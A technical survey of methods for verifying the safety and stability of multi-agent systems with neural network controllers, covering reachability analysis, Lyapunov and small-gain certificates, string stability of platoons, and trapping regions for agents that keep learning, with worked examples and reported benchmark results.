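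Rober, Katz and colleagues get tighter sets by putting the equations for several steps into one optimization problem and drawing a box only at the end, but this takes more computation. Splitting the region into smaller pieces also tightens them, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that this can require an exponential number of calculations in the worst case.

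In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied 45 small networks that together choose turns for an unmanned aircraft to keep it away from another aircraft. They rounded the state to a grid before it reached the networks, so each network had a finite number of inputs to try and they didn't have to reason about its interior. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, looking for a path that began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. When they found one in the rounded system, they made the grid finer until the original system also failed.

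The original networks led to collisions, even with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight. Much of the earlier research had checked individual responses of these networks, such as whether they command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but correct responses of that kind don't show that the aircraft stay apart. The grid method works for a network of any size, but only if it has few inputs. Only one of the two aircraft followed a learned policy, so the case doesn't cover two learned policies that react to each other.

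### ReBAR: collisions between two learned policies

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) extends backprojection to collisions between agents with a method called ReBAR. A fixed obstacle has a backprojection set that covers a limited area of the map. But another agent can be anywhere, so in map coordinates the positions that might lead to a collision fill the whole arena, and the calculation yields nothing useful.

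ReBAR therefore uses the relative position p, which is the position of agent 2 minus that of agent 1. Collisions then always fall in the same small area around p = 0, wherever in the arena they happen. For two agents with a radius of 0.5, Dong and colleagues represent this area as a square from −1 to 1 in each direction.

Before release, the method computes a polygon around the relative positions that lead to a collision. For each of a chosen set of directions a, it solves

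minimize a · p(now), subject to p(next) lying in the collision square,

with the motion equations and both policies as further constraints. If the minimum is b, every relative position that leads to a collision satisfies a · p ≥ b. This draws one side of the polygon. Each problem is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Here such a variable records whether a ReLU unit is active, so the program represents the networks exactly. The constraints also allow for errors in the positions that the agents measure.

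If the whole polygon lies inside the collision square, the agents can collide at the next step only if they already overlap. Agents that start apart are therefore still apart after one step. The same argument applies to every later step as long as they stay in the operating range, so calculating one step can prove safety for an unlimited time.

If the polygon extends beyond the square, it can still be used to check for collisions while the agents run. The check determines whether the agents' current positions, allowing for measurement error, could be in the polygon. If not, the agents can't collide at the next step. The check is a linear program with no networks in it, so it is fast enough to support a filter on the agents' actions. For a longer warning, the tester uses the polygon as the new collision set and goes back another step.

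Dong and colleagues tested ReBAR on two networks trained on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established rule for avoiding collisions. The networks' mean squared error was only 0.001, but the polygon still extended beyond the collision square, especially where agent 2 was to the lower right of agent 1. This was as expected, because agent 2's goal was to the upper left of agent 1's, so their paths crossed. The calculation allowed position errors of up to 0.5, as large as an agent's radius, so it doesn't show that the agents would collide if the networks received exact positions.

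Computing the polygon took 11.2 seconds, and each online check took 1.4 milliseconds. In a version where the networks controlled acceleration instead of velocity, computing the polygon took 9.7 seconds. Dong and colleagues ran two million simulations, and the polygon enclosed all the collision-prone positions they found. It was also much smaller than the backreachable set. They then computed polygons for up to five steps back, which again enclosed the sampled positions. They plot the gap between the polygons and the samples but don't report the size of the excess area.

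Relative position is suitable for studying collisions between agents, but not every kind of instability. In the two-agent example, (0, 0) and (2, 2) both have a relative deviation of zero, but the pair is at rest at (0, 0) and diverges from (2, 2). Even for collisions, the polygon doesn't account for where the agents are in the arena, so it marks a relative position as dangerous everywhere if it leads to a collision anywhere.

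### ReBAR-MA: larger teams, pair by pair

For larger teams, ReBAR-MA computes one polygon for each pair of agents. If every polygon lies inside its collision square, no two agents that start apart can collide. A policy may react to the whole team, so each pair's program lets the other agents be anywhere in the operating range. The result therefore holds wherever they are in that range, which a calculation with average neighbours can't guarantee. Allowing every position also causes more false alarms, because some of those arrangements might never occur.

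Dong and colleagues timed the method on teams of up to ten agents, whose networks had two layers of 20 ReLU units. The last column below is the time per pair multiplied by the number of pairs.

| Agents | Pairs | Polygon, seconds per pair | Online check, milliseconds per pair | All polygons in sequence, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 201.5 | 1.49 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 202.0 | 1.31 | 34 |
| 7 | 21 | 260.4 | 1.38 | 91 |
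| 10 | 45 | 321.7 | 1.60 | 241 |

The time per pair rises slowly as the team grows because each program still contains only two networks. With enough computers to handle all 45 pairs at once, analyzing the largest team takes between five and six minutes. These agents had not learned to avoid one another, so the experiment shows that the method can find dangerous positions in a team of ten, but does not show that it can prove a competent team safe.

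### Forward sets for platoons and power networks

The forward method in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) uses the fact that many agents react to only a few neighbours. It keeps a separate box for each agent and computes the next one from the current boxes of that agent and its neighbours. For two vehicles in a line, this took 7 seconds, compared with 75 seconds when the whole team was treated as one large system. For five vehicles, the times were 21 seconds and more than 11 hours. Gates and colleagues report that both methods gave the same bounds.

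The largest platoon tested had nine vehicles, each with a small network trained to imitate a conventional controller. The test changed the target speed by 2 and followed the platoon for five steps of 0.1 seconds. Each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, and in the model a disturbance moves back by at most one vehicle per step. The change in speed therefore couldn't have got past the fifth vehicle, so the test is too short to check string stability.

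A second test covered four connected areas of a power network over three one-second steps after a change in load. Some agents had two neighbours, and the areas had different dynamics. Gates and colleagues also repeated the platoon calculation with 1% uncertainty in each vehicle's model. The sets grew, as expected, because a vehicle that differs slightly from its model can reach more states.

The boxes work well for vehicles that stay close to a planned speed. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness as with the fixed obstacle when agents must go around each other. In their test, one agent avoided another that stood still. The forward set covered both ways around the still agent, so it indicated a possible collision, whereas ReBAR proved the pair safe.

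### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward computation. FABRIC computes forward sets from the start for most of the run and backward sets from the forbidden states for the last few steps. No run can fail if every forward set avoids the forbidden states and the last one also avoids all the backward sets.

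With disturbances, the backward calculation has two versions. The may-reach set contains the states from which at least one disturbance leads to the target, and the must-reach set contains those from which every disturbance does. Suppose noise of up to ±0.1 affects agent 1's next deviation in the two-agent example. The pair may reach x₁ ≥ 2.2 in one step if 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂ is at least 2.1, and must reach it if the sum is at least 2.3. To prove that the system avoids a forbidden set, FABRIC needs an over-approximation of the may-reach set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs an under-approximation of the must-reach set, and this under-approximation must contain the last forward set.

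Much of the improvement comes from repeating the backward calculation. The first pass has to allow for the whole operating range, so it gives a large box. The next pass uses that box in place of the operating range, which allows tighter bounds on the network and the physics and so gives a smaller box. This continues until the box stops shrinking. For a simulated aircraft with six state variables, repeating the calculation reduced the volume of the backward set by a factor of about 200, making it more than 2,900 times smaller than the set from an older method.

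The table gives the time in seconds to check each benchmark with its largest network.

| Benchmark | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding forbidden states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 20 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car | 50 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude | 10 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

On the cart, the backward steps took more time than they saved. The speedup was largest on the car, where only three of the 50 steps were backward. One forward run checks both properties, so a fair comparison adds FABRIC's two times. With the times added, FABRIC was still almost four times as fast as the forward run on the car but took twice as long on the aircraft.

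Each of the three benchmarks is a single system with one network. The car has four state variables, so two such cars would have eight, more than any system in these tests.

### Newer work with several agents

Recent multi-agent studies each cover only part of the problem. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports 140 outdoor flights using forward sets, including six by a swarm of eight drones. Each drone computed a box around the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. An overlap between two boxes triggered avoiding action. In one comparison, boxes computed in 0.001 seconds overlapped, while those computed in 0.05 seconds were tighter and did not.

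A check took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting the boxes. The calculation was quick because it assumed that each drone would continue at its measured velocity. It contained no learned policy, so it can't show in advance which situations a policy would handle badly.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) deals with learned agents that have a memory, so their actions depend on their history as well as their current observation. A box around all possible memory values includes combinations that no real history could produce, and these cause false alarms. Describing the real histories exactly is computationally infeasible, so Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to recognize plausible memory values, sample from those, and estimate how often the agent chooses a bad action.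 The result is a probability with an error margin rather than a proof.

For a team, they assess each agent separately and report the worst result. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it misses actions that are harmful only in combination. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a closed-loop network with memory both forward and backward in time, but only for a single system.

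### Limits of the calculation

ReBAR and the platoon method work only with linear motion equations, and ReBAR also requires feedforward networks built from units such as ReLU. FABRIC accepts nonlinear equations, but the tester still has to know them. None of the three methods can handle a policy that acts on camera images, because the tester would need an equation for the image that each joint state produces.

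Networks also have to be small. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the policy of a single robot had hidden layers of only 26 units so that a reachability tool could analyse it. Analysing each state still took an average of 2.5 seconds on ten processor threads, so one path took almost four minutes.

Most of these methods check for failure only at the time steps, so they can miss a collision between steps. In the ReBAR experiment, each agent could move by up to 1 in each direction per step. If the relative position goes from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), both positions lie outside the collision square, but the straight line between them passes through it. A shorter time step reduces this problem but requires more steps to cover the same period.

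More steps take more computation, but a short horizon can miss most of the unstable region. With the recorded collision limit of 2.05, going back five steps in the two-agent example covers about 13% of the operating range, which is less than a third of the starts that fail within 20 steps. The tester can stop stepping back after finding a set that contains its own backprojection, as ReBAR's collision square does when the polygon fits inside it. Without such a set, the tester has to keep stepping back or find another kind of proof that covers all later steps, such as a Lyapunov function.

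## Certifying a region from which the agents settle

A Lyapunov function can be used to prove that the agents settle, with no need to follow any run to its end. It gives each joint state a number that works like stored energy. The number is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the agents reach the equilibrium. A single proof then covers all later steps, which a calculation over a fixed number of steps can't do.

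### The Lyapunov conditions

Let x* be the equilibrium and g the closed-loop rule. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives these conditions for a function V on a set S that the system never leaves:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for every x in S, for some κ > 0

The second condition means that V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. If both conditions hold, every run that starts in S settles at x*.

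In the two-agent example, let V be the size of the larger deviation. In the square where V ≤ 1, V falls by at least 10% each step and the pair never leaves, so V certifies the square. Outside the square, V can rise. At (2, 2), for example, it rises by 10%.

The pair can also settle from a state outside the certified region, such as (2, −2). The certified square covers 25% of the operating range, but the pair settles from about 59% of the range. A tester who labeled everything outside the square unstable would therefore mislabel about a third of the range. The map needs three labels: certified, confirmed to fail, and undecided.

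A different function can certify some of the undecided states. One example is V = |x₁ + x₂| + 0.3 |x₁ − x₂|, which gives little weight to the difference because the difference shrinks quickly. V falls by at least 1% per step wherever it is at most 1.4. Its value at (2, −2) is 1.2, so that state is now certified. Its value at (1, 1) is 2, so the new region excludes that state, although the square includes it. Both proofs are valid, so the tester can combine the two regions, which cover about 43% of the range.

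### Checking every state in a box

Nobody can check these inequalities by hand for a neural policy, and sampled runs can only show that violations are rare. A neural network verifier calculates bounds that hold for every input in a box. The α,β-CROWN verifier treats the environment's rule, the policies and V as one chain of simple operations. It encloses each operation between two straight lines, then combines the lines from the output back to the input. This gives a linear lower bound on the whole expression, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

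For a ReLU unit whose input x ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a tester has to show that ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1 is positive for every x from −1 to 1. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, which is too low to prove the claim. But ReLU(x) is never below the line 0.5x, and replacing it with that line gives a lower bound of 0.5x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves the claim. The second bound is tighter because it takes into account that both terms depend on the same x.

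With α = 0, the verifier would have got −0.4 again. It would then split the interval at zero. On the left half the ReLU is exactly 0, on the right half it is exactly x, and the expression is at least 0.1 on both. This procedure, called branch and bound, keeps splitting the pieces where the bound is inconclusive, usually along the variable for which the slope of the bound times the width of the piece is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

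The verifier first runs a quick gradient search for a state that violates the condition. Its final result is "verified," "falsified" by a particular state, or "unknown" because time ran out. An "unknown" result is not evidence that the agents are unstable.

The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of agents. Halving each variable's range once makes 256 pieces for two agents with four variables each, and about a trillion for ten such agents.

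### Why the certified region is a level set

A function that decreases at every step taken from inside a box doesn't certify the box, because a run can leave it. In the two-agent example, a run starting at (1.9, 0) diverges even though the larger deviation decreases for the first three steps.

A level set consists of all states where V is below a chosen value ρ. If V falls at every step, a run that starts below ρ stays below ρ. The verifier accepts only boxes as input, so the tutorial rewrites the condition for a box B that surrounds the level set. Every x in B must satisfy

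V(x) ≥ ρ, or [ V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and g(x) is in B ]

The first alternative exempts states outside the level set. In the two-agent example, the check passes when V is the larger deviation, B is the whole operating range and ρ = 1. If V had to fall throughout the range, the check would fail at (2, 2), even though the square is a valid certified region. Requiring g(x) to stay in B prevents a run from jumping to a state where V has not been checked.

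The same approach covers bounded noise. If noise changes each deviation by at most w per step, the next value of V in the square is at most 0.9V + w, so the pair stays in the square as long as w is at most 0.1. The pair no longer settles exactly, but with w = 0.05 the larger deviation ends up at 0.5 or less.

Very close to the equilibrium, V and its decrease both approach zero, and numerical errors can obscure the decrease. Verifiers therefore often skip a small area around it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that verification with this gap can still give a practical guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the system converges to the equilibrium itself.

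### Proposing a function, checking it and retraining

The usual way to find V is to train it. A program adjusts a network until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on sampled states, and a verifier then searches for states where the conditions fail. The program adds those counterexamples to the training data and retrains the network. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

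Ledesma Martin and Pauli use it for a single agent with known equations. They first train the policy to imitate a standard linear controller, then train V for that policy, and finally train both together. To check the result, they divide a box of states into cells and calculate an upper bound on the change in V over one step from each cell. The box passes the check if every bound is negative.

The level is then set to the lowest value of V in a band around the box. The band is wide enough to contain every state the system can reach from the box in one step. A run that starts below this level can't enter the band, because V would have to rise. The region can be enlarged without retraining by checking one ring after another around the box until a ring fails.

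The table gives the average certified area over five training runs. The original boxes had areas of 576 for an inverted pendulum and 36 for a vehicle that follows a circular path. PLNet is a network built so that V always lies between two quadratic functions.

| Form of V | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, enlarged | Path, original box | Path, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
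| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The best pendulum result in the original box certified only 23% of the box, although V fell throughout it, because the level set has to fit inside the box. On the path task, the plain quadratic function gave more than twice the enlarged area of the best network, so it makes sense to try a simple function first. Both systems have only two state variables, and the pendulum is easy to control because its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque from gravity.

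This loop changes the policy along with V, so the certificate applies only to the final policy. A tester who wants to certify a frozen policy can retrain only V. A counterexample may then mean that the policy is unstable there or that V is a poor choice. In the two-agent example, the function |x₁ + x₂| + 0.3 |x₁ − x₂| rises from 1.54 to 1.55 when the pair starts at (1.05, 0.25), even though that same step takes the pair into the stable square. Simulating a run from each counterexample often shows whether the policy or V is the problem.

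According to the tutorial, the loop usually needs careful initialization and can produce functions that are hard to verify. Its alternative is to include the verifier's bounds in the training loss. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model was five times as fast to verify.

### Small-gain conditions for many agents

A single V for a large team would need every agent's state as input. The alternative is to give each agent i its own function V_i, which depends only on that agent's state, and to bound its next value by a weighted sum:

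V_i(next) ≤ γ_ii V_i + sum over neighbours j of γ_ij V_j

The small-gain condition requires the weights in each agent's sum to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε > 0. No V_j exceeds the maximum across the team, so every V_i(next) is at most 1 − ε times that maximum. The maximum therefore falls by at least a fraction ε at every step, which makes it a Lyapunov function for the team.

In the two-agent example, let V_i be the size of agent i's deviation. The weights add up to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 inside the square, which passes, and to 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 outside it, which fails.

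The condition also explains why adding agents can destabilize a team. In the earlier example, where each agent adds 0.1 of every other agent's deviation, the weights add up to 0.9 for two agents, 1.0 for three and 1.1 for four. If each agent reacted to only one neighbour, the sum would stay at 0.9 however large the team was.

Failing the condition doesn't prove instability. In the two-agent system from Chakraborty and colleagues, agent 2 keeps 0.6 of its own disturbance and receives 0.6 of agent 1's. These weights add up to 1.2, so the system fails the condition, but every disturbance still dies out. Halving agent 2's function, so that V₂ = |x₂|/2, changes its weights to 0.6 and 0.3. They now add up to 0.9, and the team meets the condition. A training program can search for such functions and weights together. No choice of functions would help in the outer zone of the two-agent example, because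 equal deviations grow there.

### String stability

A line of agents is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes along the line. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a formal version that also applies to networks of other shapes. After k steps, the agents must satisfy

largest deviation ≤ β(largest starting deviation, k) + μ(largest disturbance)

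Here β decreases to zero as k grows, and μ increases with the size of the disturbance. Neither function may depend on the number of agents, so adding agents to a platoon can't weaken the bound.

Stability of each agent does not imply this. Suppose each vehicle in a line follows the rule

x_i(next) = 0.5 x_i + 0.6 x_(i−1)

where x_(i−1) is the deviation of the vehicle ahead. A vehicle behind one with no deviation halves its own deviation at every step. A line of any fixed length also comes to rest once the leader does. But if the leader holds a deviation of 1, the first follower settles at 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, the second at 1.44 and the tenth at about 6.2. Replacing 0.6 with 0.4 gives 0.8 for the first follower and 0.11 for the tenth.

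The small-gain condition distinguishes the two lines, because the weights add up to 1.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Zhou and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient for string stability, provided that each V_i grows with the size of its agent's deviation. With disturbances, the weighted sum gains an extra term ψ times the size of the disturbance, and the largest function obeys

largest V after k steps ≤ (1 − ε)^k × (largest V at the start) + (ψ/ε) × (largest disturbance)

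The number of agents doesn't appear in this bound. Zhou and colleagues check the inequality only within a bounded operating region, so the bound holds as long as the agents stay there.

### Learning one function per agent

Earlier neural certificates mainly covered single agents, or teams whose members don't affect one another's motion. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) extended them to networks of coupled agents by training Lyapunov functions that each depend on one agent's state. An agent's function has to fall only when its value is at least a set fraction of the highest value among its neighbours' functions. If the fraction is 0.9 and the neighbours' functions are at 1 and 2, the agent's function must fall once it reaches 1.8, but may rise for a while below that.

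Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare each agent with its neighbours, rather than with the whole network as in older theory. A truck in the middle of a line of 100 must therefore meet the same condition as one in the middle of a line of five, and the two can share a function and a policy.

They trained policies on five trucks and on four drones, then used them on 100 trucks and 100 drones without further training. In both large systems, their method had the lowest tracking error of the three methods that could be applied at that size, up to 75% lower than reinforcement learning. Training a centralized policy for the 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours. In a network of five microgrids (local electricity grids), however, a reinforcement learning method guided by a single Lyapunov function earned more reward than their method, 2,235 against 2,027.

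These experiments show that the training produces good policies, but they don't certify a region. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they learned the functions from a finite number of samples without verifying them, so the functions are only candidates.

### Verifying string stability with a margin for model error

Zhou and colleagues add the missing verification. Each agent's inequality involves only that agent and its neighbours, so they replace one large query about the team with a small query for each agent. If a query fails, they add the counterexample and 20 slightly shifted copies to the training data. They then retrain the functions, the weights and the policies, with a penalty for departing from the original policies.

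They don't assume that the equations of motion are known. A network learns the motion from data, and the verifier checks that network instead of the real system. To make the result valid for the real system, they require the inequality to hold with room to spare. The margin for agent i must be at least

L_V × [ e + ½ (L_f + L_m) × |Δ| ]

In this formula, e is the largest model error on a grid of test points, and |Δ| is the length of the diagonal of one grid cell. L_V, L_f and L_m bound how quickly V_i, the real motion and the learned motion, respectively, can change with their inputs. The bracket therefore bounds the model error both at and between grid points.

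For the square in the two-agent example, suppose the largest error on the grid is 0.001 and the grid spacing is 0.002. L_V is 1 and the other two constants are about 0.81, so the margin is about 0.0033. The true weights add up to 0.9. If the tester raises both weights by 0.025, they add up to 0.95, which still meets the small-gain condition. The check then passes wherever the two deviations average at least 0.066 in size.

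The check fails near the equilibrium. Every function is zero at the equilibrium, so without a disturbance, no inequality with a positive margin can hold there. The tester has to exclude a small area around it, and the proof then shows that the agents get close to the equilibrium but not that they reach it.

The grid in this example has about a million points for only two variables. A drone's position and velocity plus those of one neighbour make 12 variables, so just ten values for each would require 10¹² points. A coarser grid has fewer points but needs a larger margin. The constant L_f for the real motion has to come from physics, because samples on a grid can't determine it.

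### Results for platoons, drones and microgrids

The main test of string stability used a simulated platoon in which some vehicles followed a policy trained by reinforcement learning and others followed a model of human drivers. Zhou and colleagues made the speed oscillate once every 15 seconds and measured how much the error in speed grew from one vehicle to the next. The table gives the largest value between any two neighbouring vehicles, and a value above 1 means that the error grew.

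| Policy | Oscillation of 4 m/s | Oscillation of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| Verified policy | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

With the original policy, a tester who tried only the smaller oscillation would have seen almost no growth, but the larger one more than quadrupled between two vehicles. The comparison also shows why an unverified certificate is not enough, since the method of Zhang and colleagues passed the test with the smaller oscillation but failed with the larger one. For the drones and the microgrid, the simulations show the agents recovering after a temporary disturbance to the leading agent, which is weaker evidence than a measured growth factor.

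Zhou and colleagues also measured training and verification time. The third column lists the time for training and verifying every agent, with a limit of four hours. The fourth lists the time for a smaller system whose functions and policies they reused.

| System | Agents | Whole system, seconds | With reuse, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 | 1,108 |
| Platoon | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,108 |
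| Drones | 6 | over 4 hours | 1,200 |
| Drones | 20 | over 4 hours | 1,210 |
| Microgrid | 10 | over 4 hours | 920 |
| Microgrid | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,051 |

Without reuse, six drones were already too many. With it, the time hardly depends on the number of agents.

The method can also add agents to a system that has already passed verification. If the old agents don't react to the new ones, their certificates remain valid and only the new agents need checking. This holds when vehicles join the back of a platoon in which each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead. When five vehicles joined a verified platoon of five, verification took 61 seconds instead of 236. Total time, including training, fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because training took most of it. When one drone joined a formation of three, total time fell from 706 to 360 seconds.

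Vehicles in a real fleet differ slightly, for example in mass. Zhou and colleagues show that checking the extreme cases is enough if the motion depends linearly on the varying parameters and each V_i is convex (roughly bowl-shaped). If the certificate holds with the same weights for the lightest and the heaviest truck, it holds for every truck in between.

### Reaching a goal without collisions

Agents can be string stable and still collide. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) therefore combines two functions for each agent. The Lyapunov function V_i proves that the agent reaches its goal. The barrier function h_i is negative in unsafe states and at least zero in safe ones, and its condition prevents it from falling below zero. Here the barrier function serves as a proof about the trained policy, although engineers can also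 use such functions to filter actions at run time.

The rate of change of each V_i must be at most a weighted sum of the agents' functions:

rate of change of V_i ≤ λ_i1 V_1 + λ_i2 V_2 + …

The weights on other agents can't be negative, and all eigenvalues of the matrix of weights must have negative real parts. This test is more flexible than adding up the weights, because it passes whenever the functions can be rescaled so that the sums pass. The barrier functions satisfy a similar inequality in the opposite direction. Each agent accounts for only a limited number of nearby agents at a time, and which agents these are can change as the agents move.

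The margin for error has an additional term for the length of the time step, because the verifier checks the motion one step at a time while the theorem covers continuous motion. The certificate therefore also rules out collisions that happen between steps, which most of the reachability methods above can miss.

In a platoon of one leader and three followers, the policy trained with these certificates had an average time to collision of 27.9 seconds, compared with 27.4 for the original policy and 24.0 for one trained with certificates that didn't account for cooperation. The first policy's tracking error was 12% higher than the original's. The safety gain over the original is small, and a high average doesn't rule out a few dangerous moments. In a second simulation, a leading robot and three followers moved in formation past three obstacles. Zhou and colleagues leave delays, disturbances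 and tests on real robots to future work.

### When a small certificate covers a larger team

Zhou and colleagues needed 2,223 seconds for training and verification with three followers and 7,207 seconds with six. Runs with 30 and 300 followers timed out, so they reused the three-vehicle result for those platoons, which took no extra computing time.

Both the 2025 and the 2026 paper require a one-to-one map from the agents of the new system to those of the verified one. No such map exists if the new system is larger, so the definition as written doesn't cover a move from 3 vehicles to 300. Zhang and colleagues require only that each agent and its neighbours match a group in the small system, and that agents have the same function in every group they belong to. That is enough for the small-gain condition, because each agent's weights then have the same sum as in the small system.

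The eigenvalue test depends on the whole team, so it can't be done one neighbourhood at a time. Suppose each agent in a line has a weight of −1.5 on its own function and 1 on that of each neighbour, ahead and behind. The largest eigenvalue is −0.09 for three agents but 0.12 for four, so the certificate fails for the longer line even though its agents have the same kinds of neighbourhood. If influence runs only from front to back, the eigenvalues are the agents' own weights, and the test passes at any length. Otherwise, the engineer should recalculate the eigenvalues for the full team. This takes little time even for 300 agents, since it doesn't involve the neural networks.

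### A platoon controller with stability built in

An engineer can restrict the network so that every policy it can represent is stable, rather than search for a certificate after training. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar, 2026) does this for platoons, in which each vehicle follows the one ahead. A conventional controller provides most of the control, an observer estimates and cancels disturbances, and a small network corrects for what remains.

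The guarantee comes from a limit on the network's gain, the largest ratio between the size of its output over a whole run and the size of its input. After training, a program moves the weights to the nearest values that respect this limit. Let γ_d be the gain of the conventional system from a disturbance to the vehicle's state, and γ_m the gain of the network. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most γ_d γ_m, so the vehicle is stable if this product is below 1. The total effect of a disturbance is then at most

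γ_d (1 + γ_m) / (1 − γ_d γ_m)

times its size. If γ_d = 2 and γ_m = 0.3, the factor is 6.5. Without the network it would be 2. Adding the network can therefore weaken the worst-case guarantee even if it improves typical performance. String stability requires a second limit on γ_m, which takes account of disturbances from the vehicles ahead.

Delgado and colleagues tested the controller on real model vehicles of about 4 kg, with one leader and two followers. The network reduced the first follower's error in relative speed by 33% and its error in spacing by 41%. For the second follower, the reductions were 30% and 12%. Two followers are too few to show whether a disturbance would grow along a long line, so the evidence for longer platoons comes from the proof.

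That proof assumes that the vehicles carry out every command exactly. It does not account for limits on how hard and how quickly they can accelerate or brake, so it no longer applies once the controller commands more than a vehicle can deliver.

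## Checking agents that keep learning after release

The maps and certificates described so far apply only to the policies the tester examined. If the agents keep learning after release, an update to one agent's policy can destabilize the whole system.

In the two-agent example, suppose each agent adjusts its own outer gain, c₁ or c₂. In the long run, each step multiplies the deviations in the outer zone by 0.8 + √(c₁c₂). With c₁ = 0.16 and c₂ = 0.2, this factor is 0.98, and the pair settles from every starting point. If agent 2 then raises its gain to 0.3, the factor becomes 1.02 and the pair diverges from (2, 2), although agent 1 still follows the policy that the tester approved.

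Each agent's learning also changes the problem that the others are trying to solve. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* expresses this as

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = sum over the others' actions of P(s′ | s, all actions) × (probability that the others choose those actions in s)

The probability that agent i's action a_i leads from state s to state s′ changes whenever another agent updates its policy, even if the environment's own rules stay the same. The paper calls this change kernel drift. Agent i's past experience then comes from conditions that no longer hold.

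### Trapping regions

Mapping the joint states again after every update would be slow. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, check instead whether learning can ever take the agents outside a chosen set of strategies. Let w be the list of all the agents' adjustable parameters. One learning step is

w(next) = w + r F(w)

where r is the learning rate and F is the direction in which the agents' learning algorithms move w. A closed and bounded set T is a trapping region if w(next) lies strictly inside T for every w in T. Learning that starts in T then never leaves it. If T is also convex, it contains an equilibrium where learning would stop, although the agents may never reach it.

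If the learning rate is small enough, the tester has to check only the boundary of T, because small steps can't leave T without first coming close to its boundary. When T is a box, F must increase each parameter at its lower limit and decrease it at its upper limit, whatever the values of the other parameters.

In the two-agent example, take the box in which both outer gains lie between 0 and 0.19. Every pair of gains in it is safe, because the small-gain weights of each agent add up to at most 0.99. Suppose learning follows

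F₁ = 0.1 − c₁ + 0.5 (c₂ − 0.1)
F₂ = 0.1 − c₂ − 0.5 (c₁ − 0.1)

Where c₁ = 0.19, F₁ lies between −0.14 and −0.045, so c₁ falls. Learning also moves inward on the other three sides, so the box is a trapping region. If the factor 0.5 were 2, F₁ would be +0.09 at (0.19, 0.19). Learning from that point would still end at (0.1, 0.1), but c₁ would first rise above 0.19 and leave the box. Proving that learning converges therefore doesn't prove that it stays inside the box.

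A trapping region can also contain unsafe strategies, so the tester has to prove separately that the strategies inside it are safe, here using the small-gain condition.

### Checking the boundary

Czechowski and Oliehoek give one algorithm for learning rules with known equations. It needs a number L that bounds how quickly F can change. For each side of the box, the algorithm evaluates F at the centre:

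1. If F points outward or along the side, T is not a trapping region.
2. If F points inward by more than L times half the side's diagonal, it must point inward everywhere on that side, which passes.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the side along its longest direction and checks each half in the same way.

In the gain example, L is 1.5. On the side where c₁ = 0.19, the inward push at the centre is 0.0925, below the required 0.1425. The side passes after two rounds of halving.

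The result holds for any learning rate r below m/(LM), where m is the smallest inward component of F on the boundary and M is the largest component of F anywhere in T. F still points inward within a distance m/L of each side, and a step of at most rM is too short to cross that layer. For the gains, the limit is about 0.18.

If the tester can only observe learning in a simulator, a second algorithm samples F at evenly spaced points on each side. It rejects T if F points outward at any of them. A pass is not a proof, because F might point outward between the points, unless the tester can also show that F changes too slowly for that.

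### Adversarial networks, companies and traffic lights

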